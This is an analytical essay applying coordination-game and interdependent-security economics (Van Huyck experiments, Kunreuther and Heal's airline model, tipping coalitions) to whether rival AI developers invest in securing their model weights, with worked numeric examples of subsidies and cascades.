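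A negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of due care, and only a party that falls below it pays for the others' losses. Suppose the standard is the three developers' joint optimum, and A and B meet it. If C stays at 50%, it has an even chance of owing 30, for an expected payment of 15. Meeting the standard costs it only an extra 1.67, so it complies. Unlike under the side payment, C bears this cost itself and ends up 0.86 worse off than before. If the court also counts outsiders' losses, the same rule can support a level of 97.7%.

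Low-effort equilibria can survive even under this rule, but Varian points out that a legal standard makes clear what level of effort everyone should expect from the others. A court would still have to establish how careful a developer had been.

### Which equilibrium people reach

So far we have assumed that the members reach the best equilibrium. There is a theoretical case for this if they act in turn and can see what earlier members did. If A moves first, then B, then C, A knows that C will match any effort up to 0.69 but no higher. If A chooses 0.69, B and C do best to match it, so A has no reason to choose less or more. The only outcome is then for all three to choose 0.69, the top of the range. Hirshleifer used this argument to defend the best equilibrium as the reasonable prediction.

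Under total effort, reliability can be lower when developers take turns choosing their spending. If A moves first and contributes nothing, B will buy 2.30 units for its own benefit. A then gets a payoff of 18, compared with 16 if it pays for everything itself, and reliability falls from 95% to 90%.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory's prediction that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot. Their laboratory results strongly confirmed the theory when subjects moved in turn. When subjects chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

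The number of players mattered a lot. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) count Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment as confirming the prediction of an efficient outcome for two players, and write that the prediction also fares well with three. They treat games with more than three players as a separate case.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) provides the best-known evidence on larger groups. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if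 everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort, and the same group played again.

Some of the groups went on to play a version in which effort was free, then the original version again, and finally the original version in pairs.

| Version | What the students did |
|---|---|
| Large group, effort costs 10 cents a step | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
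| Large group, effort is free | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| Large group, cost restored | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs, effort costs 10 cents a step | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| New pairs each round, same cost | No clear trend |

The students' play in the free version suggests that they understood the game. Doubt about the others held them back in the costly version, and a run of good rounds did not remove it. As soon as effort cost something again, the group's effort fell again, faster than the first time.

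The payoffs show why group size matters so much. For a student choosing between 7 and 1, 7 earns 60 cents more than 1 if everyone else chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone else chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore makes sense only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it too. With one partner, the student needs to be only 50% confident in that partner. With three others who decide independently, the student must be 79% confident in each, and with fourteen, 95%. Crawford makes the same point, that high effort seems a good bet to most people in a small group but not in a large one.

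Another advantage of fixed pairs is that one partner can lead. A student who moves from 1 to 7 while the partner stays at 1 gives up 60 cents in that round, but gains 60 cents in every later round if the partner follows. In a group of fifteen, a single leader does not change the announced minimum. Crawford thought that students in fixed pairs may have tried to influence their partners in this way, while those in the other versions mostly used past rounds to guess what people would do next. Making the leader's choice visible may not be enough, since announcing everyone's choices in a few sessions seemed to make little difference.

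### What helps a group climb

In *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that others have repeated the collapse in groups of as few as six. Even so, they conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The early experiments combined conditions that make coordination hard, and groups did better in later experiments that changed those conditions. Subjects coordinated better when the best outcome paid more or effort cost less. Longer play also helped, though not every group reached the best outcome. In another experiment, subjects chose among 101 levels of effort instead of seven, which made it cheap to try a small increase, and groups tended to drift towards the efficient outcome. That experiment also ran for twice as many rounds, so the finer steps may not fully explain the improvement.

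Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player game in which communication greatly improved coordination. Each player could take a safe 800 points or try for 1,000 and get nothing if the other player didn't also try. Trying was worthwhile only if the other player was at least 80% likely to do the same. Subjects changed partners between rounds. Coordination failure was widespread without messages, still significant when one player could send a message, and absent when both could. A one-way announcement of intentions, which is roughly what a leader makes, was less effective than an exchange.

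Advice from earlier players has worked less well. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* mentions an experiment with up to nine successive generations of players, each of which could pass advice to the next. Most groups still failed to coordinate efficiently, except in a version where the experimenters had manipulated the advice. The same paper explains why long play might help. A stuck group can escape if its members all happen to try a higher effort at once, and long play gives them more chances to do so. The paper also notes Crawford's reply that members who experiment may try lower efforts too.

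Relationships outside the game may also matter. In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) adapted a psychological scale of how close people feel to one another and found that close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria. This is an association, so it doesn't show that bringing rivals closer together would have the same effect.

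Talking matters more when members do not know each other's costs. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that some other developer will stop at 50% reliability. Any effort B makes beyond 0.69 then has only an even chance of helping, so B's preferred reliability drops from 90% to 80%. If the others reason the same way about B, everyone makes less effort than they would if they knew each other's costs.

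*Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, a preliminary draft by Barbieri and Malueg (2011), works out spending for a whole group when the least secure member sets the level and members don't know each other's costs. It finds that even the best equilibrium is inefficient. With two members and one particular spread of costs, its formula gives average protection of one third, while members who knew each other's costs could reach one half.

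They also find that if members can only report whether their costs are low or high, honesty is not an equilibrium. This is probably because such a vague report leaves some doubt, so a member with high costs gains by sounding keener than it is and drawing more effort from the rest. If members can state their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium, and they do as well as if they had known each other's costs from the start. The group then settles at the level its highest-cost member prefers, so that member gains nothing by misreporting to change it. For developers, this favours detailed disclosure to each other over general assurances that they take security seriously, though their security staff may be unwilling to give a competitor such details.

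### How far the experiments apply to developers

The small number of leading developers is the best reason for optimism. Three or four companies trade places at the frontier, which is close to the number at which Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt see the theory's good record end. In the earlier two-developer example, where a measure cost 6 and was worth 8 if both adopted it, A had to be 75% sure of B. With the same payoffs, A must be 87% sure of each rival if there are two, and 91% if there are three. A fourth or fifth company at the frontier makes the problem harder even if it is as willing to invest as the others, because each developer then has one more company to be sure of.

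For a company that cares only about average returns, higher stakes strengthen the case for investing only if the benefit grows faster than the cost. In these games, the confidence it needs that all its rivals will invest equals the cost of investing divided by the benefit if everyone invests. If both become a million times larger, it needs as much confidence as before. If the benefit alone triples, so that the measure costs 6 and is worth 24, a developer with three rivals needs to be only 63% sure that each will invest. More powerful models could raise the benefit by making a leak more damaging to their owners. But protection against a state costs far more than protection against criminals, so the cost may well rise at the same time.

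Some remedies that work in the laboratory depend on conditions that AI developers lack. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let subjects choose whom to play with, and groups of every size they tried reached the fully efficient outcome, with welfare 40% to 60% higher than without the choice. Initially, subjects who made high efforts excluded those who made low ones, and the excluded subjects learned to make higher efforts. Exclusion protected the subjects who used it, because an excluded subject's low effort could no longer hurt them. A and B can refuse to work with C, but they would still be harmed if a thief stole C's model. They would have to withhold something, such as warnings about current attacks, and hope that C values it enough to improve its security.

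The leading developers deal with each other repeatedly, which should help them as it helped the fixed pairs. But a round of the experiment took minutes, and RAND allows six to twelve months just to reach SL3. If each round took that long, seven rounds would take three and a half to seven years, and the leading companies may have changed by then.

Students also learned the group's lowest effort after every round. Developers learn much less from experience, even about themselves. A company with a 10% annual risk of a breach has an 81% chance of getting through two years without one, and a company with a 1% risk has a 98% chance, so two years without a breach hardly distinguish them. An undetected breach also looks the same as good security. To learn from each other as the fixed pairs did, developers would need a way to inspect each other's defences, or an inspector they all trust, long before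 a theft reveals who was weakest.

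## Working out whether rivals' breaches cancel the return on a developer's own security

A developer deciding whether to spend money on security has reason to ask how much of the benefit would remain if its rivals were careless. The economists Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked out an answer in *Interdependent Security* for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs.

Their main example is Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a sequel also called *Interdependent Security*, report that terrorists checked in the bag containing the bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. The bag was transferred to a Pan Am feeder flight at Frankfurt and then to flight 103 in London. They say nobody inspected it at either airport because staff at each assumed that someone had already done so in Malta. Pan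 Am would not have found the bomb even if it had perfectly screened every bag it checked in itself.

### Two airlines

The simplest version of the model has two airlines, A and B. Each can screen the bags it checks in, at a cost of c per trip. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, at a loss of L. Screening reduces that risk to zero, but neither airline has time to check bags that arrive from the other. If B doesn't screen, there is a further probability q that one of its bags blows up A's plane. A second bomb on the same plane adds nothing to the loss. The table gives A's expected cost.

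| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | c | c + qL |
| A does not screen | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The last cell includes the factor (1 − p) because a bomb from B matters only if a bomb in A's own bags has not already destroyed the plane.

If B screens, A does better to screen whenever c is less than pL. If B does not screen, A has to compare c + qL with pL + (1 − p)qL. Subtracting qL from both sides leaves pL − pqL on the right, so A should screen only if:

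c < pL(1 − q)

This condition is stricter because A's screening now saves the plane only when A's own bags contain a bomb and B's don't. If both airlines' bags contain one, A loses the plane despite paying for the screening.

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 0.1, q is 0.2, L is 1,000 and c is 95. A's expected costs are then:

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 95 | 295 |
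| A does not screen | 100 | 280 |

Screening saves A 5 if B also screens, but costs A an extra 15 if B does not. There are two equilibria. Either both airlines screen and pay 95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. A should screen only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to do so. With the other numbers unchanged, the kind of problem the airlines have depends on the cost of screening.

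| Cost of screening | What the airlines do |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both screen, whatever they expect of each other |
| 80 to 100 | Either both screen or neither does |
| 100 to 280 | Neither screens, though both would gain if both did |
| Above 280 | Neither screens, and they would not gain by screening together |

If screening costs each airline between 80 and 100, the airlines can fail to coordinate, and trust is enough to fix this. If it costs between 100 and 280, the problem is free-riding, since each airline would stop screening even if it were sure the other would continue. If the airlines' costs differ by more than 20, one may screen while the other doesn't.

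The working paper reverses the condition for two equilibria in one place, printing it as pL < c < pL(1 − q), which no cost can satisfy. The correct condition is pL(1 − q) < c < pL. The error remains in Kunreuther and Heal's revised version of December 2002.

Separate insurers would not solve the airlines' problem. If B does not screen, screening by A saves A's insurer an expected 80, which is too little to fund a discount that covers the cost of 95. A single insurer for both airlines could insist that both screen, and would save 280 on each. Another solution is to make an airline pay for damage that its bags do to others. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that it would then screen at any cost below (p + q)L, or 300 in this example. But this requires proving whose bag did the damage, which took many months of forensic work after Lockerbie.

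### From one rival to many

In the model, adding more airlines changes little because an unprotected airline passes a dangerous bag to only one other airline. With n airlines, each of the others receives the bag with probability q/(n − 1), which falls as n grows.

Computer networks behave differently, because a virus that infects one machine can spread to all the others. Kunreuther and Heal's formulas imply that a member with m unprotected neighbours should then invest, even if none of them does, when:

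c < pL(1 − q)^m

The protected member escapes harm only if none of its m neighbours passes the virus on, so each added neighbour lowers its chance of escape. The table shows the most that protection is worth to a member whose neighbours are all unprotected, with p fixed at 0.1, q at 0.2 and L at 1,000.

| Unprotected others | Airlines | Computer network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 41 |
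| 9 | 81.7 | 13 |
| 99 | 81.9 | Almost nothing |

Kunreuther and Heal write X(10,0) for the expected loss that nine unprotected airlines inflict on a tenth that has invested in security. With these numbers, that loss is about 183. The working paper gives it as 18.4 in one place and 18.6 in another, which is roughly the correct figure multiplied by p. The mistake hardly affects the threshold, which the paper gives as 81.6 and then 81.4 instead of 81.7.

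The paper also claims that if one failure can harm everyone, investing in protection is worthwhile whatever the others do only if protection is free. That holds only as the number of unprotected members grows without limit. In a group with nine unprotected members, which is larger than the group of leading AI developers, investing is still worthwhile at a cost of up to 13.

Developers resemble the computer network more than the airlines, because a thief can use a stolen model against every developer's interests at once, whereas a bomb is used up when it explodes. *You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) describes an even closer hypothetical case, in which small neighbouring countries each have one nuclear reactor. A meltdown in any country contaminates them all, so a neighbour's reactor is as likely to ruin a country as its own is, and q equals p. With two countries, p = 0.1 and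 L = 1,000, safeguards are worth 100 to a country if its neighbour has them and 90 if it doesn't.

### What the letters mean for a developer

A security measure costs a developer c per year, including lost research time. The developer itself loses L when a thief obtains near-frontier capability. Without the measure, the chance that the thief gets it from that developer in a given year is p.

A breach at a rival can harm a developer by giving the thief a model about as good as the developer's own, which ends the developer's lead. The breach does not itself get the thief into the developer's network. So q is the chance that a thief breaches a given rival, multiplied by the chance that the theft then ends the developer's lead. If a rival has a 10% risk of a breach, and half of such breaches would end the developer's lead, q is 5%.

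This means that q can't be larger than the rival's breach risk, although in the airline example it was twice as large as p. There, p covered only bombs that exploded on the airline's own planes, and q covered other bombs, which the airline passed on. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) find the same upper limit in a company with several divisions. A division's losses may close only that division or bankrupt the whole company, as one trader's losses in Singapore did to the British bank Barings. Since bankrupting the company also closes the division, a division can't be more likely to ruin the company than to ruin itself.

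Suppose five developers each have the same breach risk, and a breach of any one is certain to make the others lose their lead. Each would lose $1 billion (an invented figure) from a leak. The table shows the most each would pay, in millions of dollars a year, to reduce its own risk to zero.

| Yearly breach risk | If all four rivals invest | If no rival invests | Second amount as a share of the first |
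|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 81% |
| 10% | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| 20% | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| 50% | 500 | 31 | 6% |

Both outcomes are possible when the cost lies between the two amounts in the same row. This range is 66% to 100% of pL at a risk of 10%, and 6% to 100% at a risk of 50%. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) say in the abstract of the published version of *Interdependent Security* that two equilibria exist for a wide range of costs and risks. For five developers, the range is wide only if breaches are likely. It also narrows if rivals' breaches are less harmful. If only half of them would make a developer lose its lead, the range starts at 81% of pL for a risk of 10% and at 32% for a risk of 50%.

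The amounts in the third column rise and then fall. A developer with four unprotected rivals will pay most when the risk is 20%. Above that, it will pay less as the risk grows, because it becomes so likely that a rival will lose a model anyway. At 50%, it would pay only $31 million for a measure that would be worth $500 million if the others had it too.

How much rivals' breaches reduce the return on a developer's own security can therefore depend on the attacker. If criminals have a 1% chance of breaching each of the five developers and a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance, a measure against criminals is worth almost as much to a developer whose rivals neglect it as to one whose rivals adopt it. A measure that works only against the intelligence service is worth very little unless the rivals adopt it too. If its rivals adopt neither, a developer might sensibly pay for the first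 measure but not the second.

Real measures don't reduce the risk to zero. If a measure cuts a developer's risk from 10% to 1%, p in the formula should be the reduction, 9 percentage points. Rivals that adopt the measure still pose a 1% risk each. With five developers, the measure is worth $59 million to each if no rival adopts it and $86 million if all of them do, compared with $66 million and $100 million for a perfect measure. The range is a little narrower, but its lower end is still about two thirds of its upper end.

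The choice of a one-year period matters more. In the model, a developer can suffer the loss only once, so the period should be how long one leak makes further leaks harmless. If new models restore a developer's lead after six months, a theft from a rival last year does not reduce the loss from a breach today. The risk per period is then about 5% instead of 10%, and the range starts at 81% of pL. If a thief could use one stolen model to catch up permanently, the period should be longer. Over five years, a yearly risk of 10% adds up to 41%, and the range starts at 12% of pL for that period. The trap is therefore much deeper for developers that fear losing their lead permanently than for those that fear losing it for six months.

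All these figures treat the breach risks as fixed, whereas a thief who avoids well-protected developers would raise the risk for the others.

### When a second breach adds to the first

So far we have assumed that a second breach adds nothing to the harm of the first, which may be too strong. In their 2004 paper, Heal and Kunreuther also allow it to add some or all of its own harm. They represent the overlap of losses with a number α (alpha), which is 1 if a second breach adds nothing and 0 if it adds its full harm.

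Let Q be the loss in money that a member expects to suffer from the others' failures. Heal and Kunreuther call it q, but it isn't the probability q of the airline example. If the member's own investment doesn't change Q, it should invest when:

c < p(L − αQ)

If the overlap α is 1 and there is a single unprotected rival, Q equals qL and the condition becomes the airline threshold, c < pL(1 − q). If α is 0, the αQ term is zero and the condition is c < pL, whatever the others do.

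Heal and Kunreuther use acid rain as an example of losses that add up. Suppose each of two countries has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 at home and another of 1,000 in the neighbouring country. If neither prevents its pollution, each expects to lose 200. Prevention saves a country 100 of its own expected losses whatever its neighbour does, so neither country's choice affects the other's incentive. But each country's pollution also adds 100 to its neighbour's expected losses. If prevention costs between 100 and 200, neither country will pay for it, even though both would be better off if both did. When losses add up instead of overlapping, countries therefore still free-ride, even though there is no coordination failure.

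If five developers each face a 10% risk of a breach, Q is $344 million when none of the four rivals invests in security. Q is the chance that a thief breaches at least one rival, multiplied by L. Security is then worth $66 million to the fifth developer if the overlap, α, is 1, $83 million if it is one half, and $100 million if it is 0. With a breach risk of 50%, the corresponding values are $31 million, $266 million and $500 million. An analyst who has established that breaches are rare can therefore use a fairly rough estimate of α, but the estimate matters a great deal if breaches are common.

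The formula also shows how much of the underinvestment trust could cure. If no rival invests, a developer won't invest once c exceeds p(L − αQ), but joint investment leaves everyone better off as long as c is below pL + (1 − αp)Q. These limits are Q apart, and between them the developers can end up with no protection although they would all prefer to invest together. Trust is enough only when c is below pL. That part of the range is αpQ wide, a fraction αp of the total.

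At a breach risk of 10% with full overlap, coordination failure accounts for one tenth of the range of costs over which developers may underinvest. In the example with five developers, coordination failure is possible at costs from $66 million to $100 million, and free-riding prevents investment at costs from $100 million to $410 million. At a breach risk of 50%, the two ranges are equally wide. When breaches are rare, getting developers to adopt a measure they neglect is therefore more likely to require a penalty or a payment than a promise, unless there is reason to think the measure's cost falls in the lower range. This calculation assumes that the developers are identical and that the measure is fully effective.

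### Losses a developer bears alone

How much a second breach adds depends on what a developer loses only when the thief robs that developer. Let D be these private losses, and S the losses it shares with its rivals, which it suffers whichever of them the thief robs. If m rivals are unprotected, the developer should invest when:

c < p[D + S(1 − q)^m]

Rivals' carelessness reduces the value of preventing the shared loss, S, but not the value of preventing the private loss, D. Suppose $600 million of a developer's $1 billion loss is private and the other $400 million is shared. With four unprotected rivals, security is worth $86 million to the developer at a breach risk of 10% per developer, and $313 million at a risk of 50%. If the whole loss were shared, security would be worth $31 million at the 50% risk. Having 40% of the loss shared affects the developer's decision in the same way as an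 overlap of 0.4 in the previous formula.

A breached developer, not its rivals, bears the costs of investigating the breach and rebuilding its systems, as well as the harm from stolen customer data and unpublished plans. The main loss it shares with rivals is their lead over the thief. If the thief sells cheap access to a copy of the model, every developer with a similar model may lose sales, and if someone uses the copy in a serious attack, the whole industry may face new rules.

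A rival's breach need not reduce the part of the return that comes from customers who care about security. Suppose A and B each have the same number of these customers, who will leave a breached developer only if the other is secure. If B is secure, A loses its own customers when it is breached. If B is breached, A's customers have nowhere safer to go, so A keeps them even if it is breached too, but it gains B's customers only by staying secure. A's security is therefore worth one set of customers in both cases.

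A developer loses customers over a breach only if they find out about it. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a breach, and this secrecy reduces private losses more than shared ones. If a spy agency quietly copies a model, the developer may face no lawsuits and lose no customers, but it still loses its lead over that agency's government. A criminal who threatens to publish customers' data imposes a large private loss. Spying therefore probably has both a higher overlap and a higher chance of success than crime, and both weaken a developer's reason to invest when its rivals don't.

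Harm to the public is part of neither D nor S, because the developer doesn't pay for it.

### Why others' investment sometimes discourages one's own

Members don't always become more willing to invest when others add protection. Heal and Kunreuther divide interdependent problems into three classes, according to what an investment protects against and whom else it helps.

| Class | Example | Effect of others' investment on one's own incentive |
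|---|---|---|
| Partial protection | Screening only the bags an airline checks in | Stronger, if losses overlap |
| Complete protection | Vaccination | Weaker |
| Benefits that spread to others | Research and development | Weaker |

A vaccine protects a person from every source of a disease, including other people who carry it. El Al got this kind of protection by screening bags that arrived from other airlines as well as its own. Suppose a disease has a 10% chance of reaching a person from the environment and a 20% chance of reaching them from an unvaccinated neighbour, and catching it costs them 1,000. The vaccine is worth 280 to that person if the neighbour is unvaccinated, but only 100 if the neighbour is vaccinated. If the vaccine costs between 100 and 280, exactly one of the two will get vaccinated.

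Research has a similar pattern for a different reason. If one firm's discovery becomes available to its rivals, each firm has less reason to look for it while another is trying. In the middle range of Heal and Kunreuther's two-member examples, either member could be the one that invests, so their claim that vaccination and research each have only one equilibrium isn't quite right. But in both classes, persuading one more member to invest gives the rest less reason to do so.

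Tipping, in which investment by a few members makes investing the best choice for all the others, is therefore possible only when protection is partial. It also requires some overlap of losses, because if α is 0, other members' choices don't change the threshold.

Securing its own model weights protects a developer only partly, because rivals' models can still be stolen. A rival that invests in security therefore makes the developer's own investment more worthwhile. Securing the weights would protect a developer almost completely only if it had a large and lasting lead, and no developer has kept one recently.

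Designing new security technology can belong to the research class. Suppose two developers, A and B, could each spend $40 million trying to design an SL5 facility, with a 50% chance of success. Whoever succeeds shares the design, which is worth $100 million to each developer. If B is not trying, A's attempt is worth an average of $50 million to A, so A goes ahead. If B is already trying, A's attempt helps only if A succeeds and B fails, a 25% chance, so it is worth an average of $25 million to A, and A waits. A second attempt would be worth an average of $50 million to the two companies together, more than it costs, but neither will pay for it alone.

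A developer may hold back from designing a facility because it expects a rival to do the work. Once a design exists, building the facility gives a developer only partial protection, but now it may hold back because it expects its rivals not to build.

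## Finding which developers would bring the others along

When losses from breaches overlap, investment by a few developers might tip all the others into investing too. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who showed in the 1970s how a few people leaving a neighbourhood could lead others like them to follow. If each follower is drawn in by those before it, the process is a cascade.

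A group can be tipped from no investment to full investment only if both are equilibria. For that, each member's cost of investing must lie between what security is worth to it when nobody else invests and what it is worth when everybody else does. Kunreuther and Heal proved in 2004 that this condition extends from two airlines to any number of members. When both equilibria exist, every member is better off if all invest than if none do.

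### Five developers and one subsidy

Suppose five developers each face a 20% risk of a breach per year, and a breach at any one of them ends the lead of all five, with each losing $1 billion. In the earlier notation, p and q are both 0.2 and L is 1,000, with amounts in millions of dollars a year. A developer with m unprotected rivals will then pay at most pL(1 − q)^m for full protection.

| Unprotected rivals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
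|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of security | 200 | 160 | 128 | 102 | 82 | 66 |

The developers' costs differ. The next table compares each developer's cost with 82, the value of security when nobody else invests, and shows how many rivals must invest before that developer wants to invest too.

| Developer | Cost | Shortfall if alone | Rivals that must invest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 1 |
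| B | 110 | 28 | 2 |
| C | 120 | 38 | 2 |
| D | 150 | 68 | 3 |
| E | 175 | 93 | 4 |

All the costs are between 82 and 200, so both equilibria exist. Nobody starts alone, because even A is 8 short.

A needs the least help, but if a government pays it the 8 it needs to invest in security, no other developer will follow. A's investment raises the value of security to each of the others by pqL(1 − q)³, or about 20, and B, the next closest to investing, needs 28.

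Paying B a little over 28 works much better. B's investment raises the value of security by 20 for each of the others, which is more than A's shortfall of 8, so A invests. C now has two rivals that have invested, which is enough for it to invest too. D then invests, followed by E. By then all four of B's rivals are protected, so security is worth 200 to B and it no longer needs the subsidy.

If each step takes a year, B needs 28 in the first year, another 8 in the second, when only A has joined it, and nothing after that. If each step takes as long as RAND allows for reaching SL3, all five steps would take two and a half to five years.

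B might even start without a subsidy if it thought the rest might follow. When nobody invests, the chance of a leak is 67%, and B expects to lose 672 a year. If B invests and everyone follows, it pays only its own 110, a gain of 562. If B invests and nobody follows, it is 28 worse off. So a one-in-twenty chance that its move will bring in all the others is enough to justify investing. But this works only if the others can see what B has done and have time to respond, which they can't if all five decide at once.

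### Is the smallest coalition the cheapest?

Kunreuther and Heal define a critical coalition as a set of members whose investment makes investing the best choice for all the others at once. The smallest one here is D and E. Once both have invested, A, B and C each have two unprotected rivals, and security is worth 128 to each, more than any of them pays. B alone isn't a critical coalition, because only A wants to follow B immediately.

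Under their looser 2006 definition, a set of members can tip the group if, once those members are certain to invest, the only equilibrium left is for everyone to invest. The others can then join one after another, so B, C, D and E each qualify alone. Under the strict weakest-link rule, security would be worth nothing to a developer until all its rivals had invested, so both definitions would require four of the five to invest first.

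The cheapest critical coalition is not always the smallest, contrary to the 2004 paper's main policy result, so a government that looks for the fewest developers to persuade may not find the lowest bill. Kunreuther and Heal price each member at its shortfall when it expects to move alone. At those prices, D and E cost 161. A, B and E cost only 129, and they are also a critical coalition because C and D then follow at once. The proof shows that a cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members, but it doesn't rule out a larger coalition whose members are cheaper.

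| Who is paid | How the others follow | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | All at once | 161 |
| A, B and E | All at once | 129 |
| B | One after another | 28 |
| A, then B | One after another | 16 |

The last option is cheapest because security is worth more to B once A has joined. A needs a payment of 8, and B then needs only another 8. To find the lowest total cost, an analyst should therefore assume that developers join one at a time and calculate each payment based on who has already joined, instead of counting members.

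### What an investment does for the others

The 2006 paper places tipping in a wider class of games, those with increasing differences, in which each member's gain from investing grows whenever another member invests. Supermodular games, the class named in the paper's title, have this property. Heal and Kunreuther prove that if a game with increasing differences has both equilibria, some set of members can tip it.

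E illustrates the reasoning. If nobody else invests, E loses 93 by investing. As the others join one by one, the loss shrinks to 73, then 47, then 15, and becomes a gain of 25 once all four have invested. Investing alone is a loss because "none invest" is an equilibrium, and investing last is a gain because "all invest" is also an equilibrium, so the loss must turn into a gain at some point as the others join. The set of developers that tips E may be large, though, and here it includes all four others. Vaccination and shared research don't have increasing differences, meaning that investing doesn't become more worthwhile as others invest.

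Both papers also rank members by how much their investment helps everyone else, and conclude that the smallest set able to tip the group is the top of the ranking. The five developers are a special case of this theorem, because they all pose the same risk to one another and so tie in the ranking, with only their costs distinguishing them. The ranking can mislead when spillovers are nearly equal but costs are not. If A posed a very slightly larger risk than the others, it would rank first, but its investment would not tip any of them.

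The ranking is more useful when spillovers differ a lot. In an example from the 2004 paper, screening bags costs two airlines 85 each and a third airline 200. Without screening, the third is three times as likely as either of the others to pass on a bomb that destroys another airline's plane. Screening is worth 63 to each of the first two when no other airline screens, and at least 90 once the third does, so making the third airline screen leads both of the others to screen too. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each, and they could easily pay the third airline to screen.

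The same can happen with developers. If E's defences are so poor that its breach risk is 40% instead of 20%, paying B no longer leads any of the others to invest in security. A would still have E as an unprotected rival, so security would be worth only 77 to A. Paying E leads all four others to invest, and it costs only 11 because E's higher risk also makes security more valuable to E. The developer to look for is therefore one that thieves can easily breach and whose model is good enough to end the others' lead.

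In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, Kearns and Ortiz looked for real airlines whose screening would lead others to screen. They used 35,362 flight reservations made on one day in August 2002 to estimate how often bags passed between 122 airlines. The records contained nothing about the cost of screening or the risk of a bomb, so they chose those values arbitrarily. Under those values, an airline should screen as long as the risk from other airlines' bags is below 10%.

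In the simulation, the small airlines all ended up screening, but the 13 largest did not, because they received so many bags from other airlines. When Kearns and Ortiz forced the three largest to screen, all the rest eventually did so too, whatever their starting point. The fifth largest started screening only after several others had. The simulation shows that a real network can have the structure that tipping needs, but because its costs were invented, it can't show that these three airlines would have tipped the industry.

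### How a cascade stops or unravels

A small change in one developer's cost can stop the cascade partway. If D's cost is 170 instead of 150, a subsidy to B still brings in A and C, but D and E each now need all four rivals to invest first, so each waits for the other. This leaves a stable equilibrium with three investors, in which the chance of a leak falls from 67% to 36%. An official who saw the cascade stop might conclude that the subsidy had failed, but a further temporary payment of 10 to D would complete the cascade. E would join once D invested, and security would then be worth 200 to D, more than its cost of 170.

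A holdout does more damage. Suppose a sixth developer, F, has the same breach risk as the others but will never invest. Kearns and Ortiz describe fixing such a member's choice and then working out what the rest will do. If A to E all start out invested, each has one unprotected rival and security is worth 160 to each. E drops out because it pays 175. D then has two unprotected rivals, so security is worth only 128 to it, and it drops out too. The value falls to 102 for C, 82 for B and 66 for A, and each drops out in turn. The only equilibrium is for no one to invest.

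A subsidy to B alone would no longer bring in anyone else. With F present, each developer needs one more rival to invest first than it did before. A needs two, and E needs five, but F won't invest, which leaves E with only four. Paying both B and E would bring in A, C and D in turn. B could then do without its subsidy, but E would need 15 a year for as long as F held out, whereas without F the expense was only temporary.

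Imperfect security can have the same effect as a holdout. So far, a developer that invests has had no remaining risk, but suppose the measure only cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. If everyone else invests, the measure is worth 166 to E, less than the 175 E pays. The remaining 2% risk at each of its four rivals is enough to make E drop out. Because the others' decisions to invest depend on E, D follows, and the rest drop out in turn, down to A, as before.

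These failures all depend on the assumption that losses overlap completely (α = 1). If α is 0.5, security is worth 141 to a developer even when none of its four rivals invests. A, B and C then invest on their own, and D and E follow. With F in the group, this value falls only to 133, and all five still invest without help.

The original trap occurs only when overlap is almost complete. If α is about 0.92 or lower, A starts by itself and the others follow. For example, if each developer bore a tenth of its loss alone, the overlap would be 0.9 and nobody would need a subsidy. With F in the group, developers would have to bear nearly two fifths of the loss alone for the cascade to start without one. It is therefore worth estimating what a breached developer loses that its rivals don't before paying anyone to start a cascade. The cascade may start anyway, or the measure may be unpopular for some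 other reason, such as a cost above its full value.

### What people do in experiments

The theory assumes that developers notice when investing has become worthwhile and then invest. Several experiments have tested whether people behave this way in games built on Kunreuther and Heal's model. In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) used a game with both equilibria. Coordination failure was pervasive when players decided at the same time. It was less common when they could choose when to move and react to one another, which fits the calculation that B might lead if the others could see it invest. Players also coordinated on investing more often when each could prevent the largest single threat to itself. For developers, that favours starting with measures against threats that mostly hurt the company breached.

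*Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) tested subsidies on 95 students. In the basic version, seven players each received 30 cents a round and might lose 24 cents. Paying 4 cents lowered a player's chance of a loss, and the chance fell further as others paid. Paying was worthwhile on average only if at least five of the other six did the same. Groups reached an equilibrium, with either everyone or no one paying, in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds.

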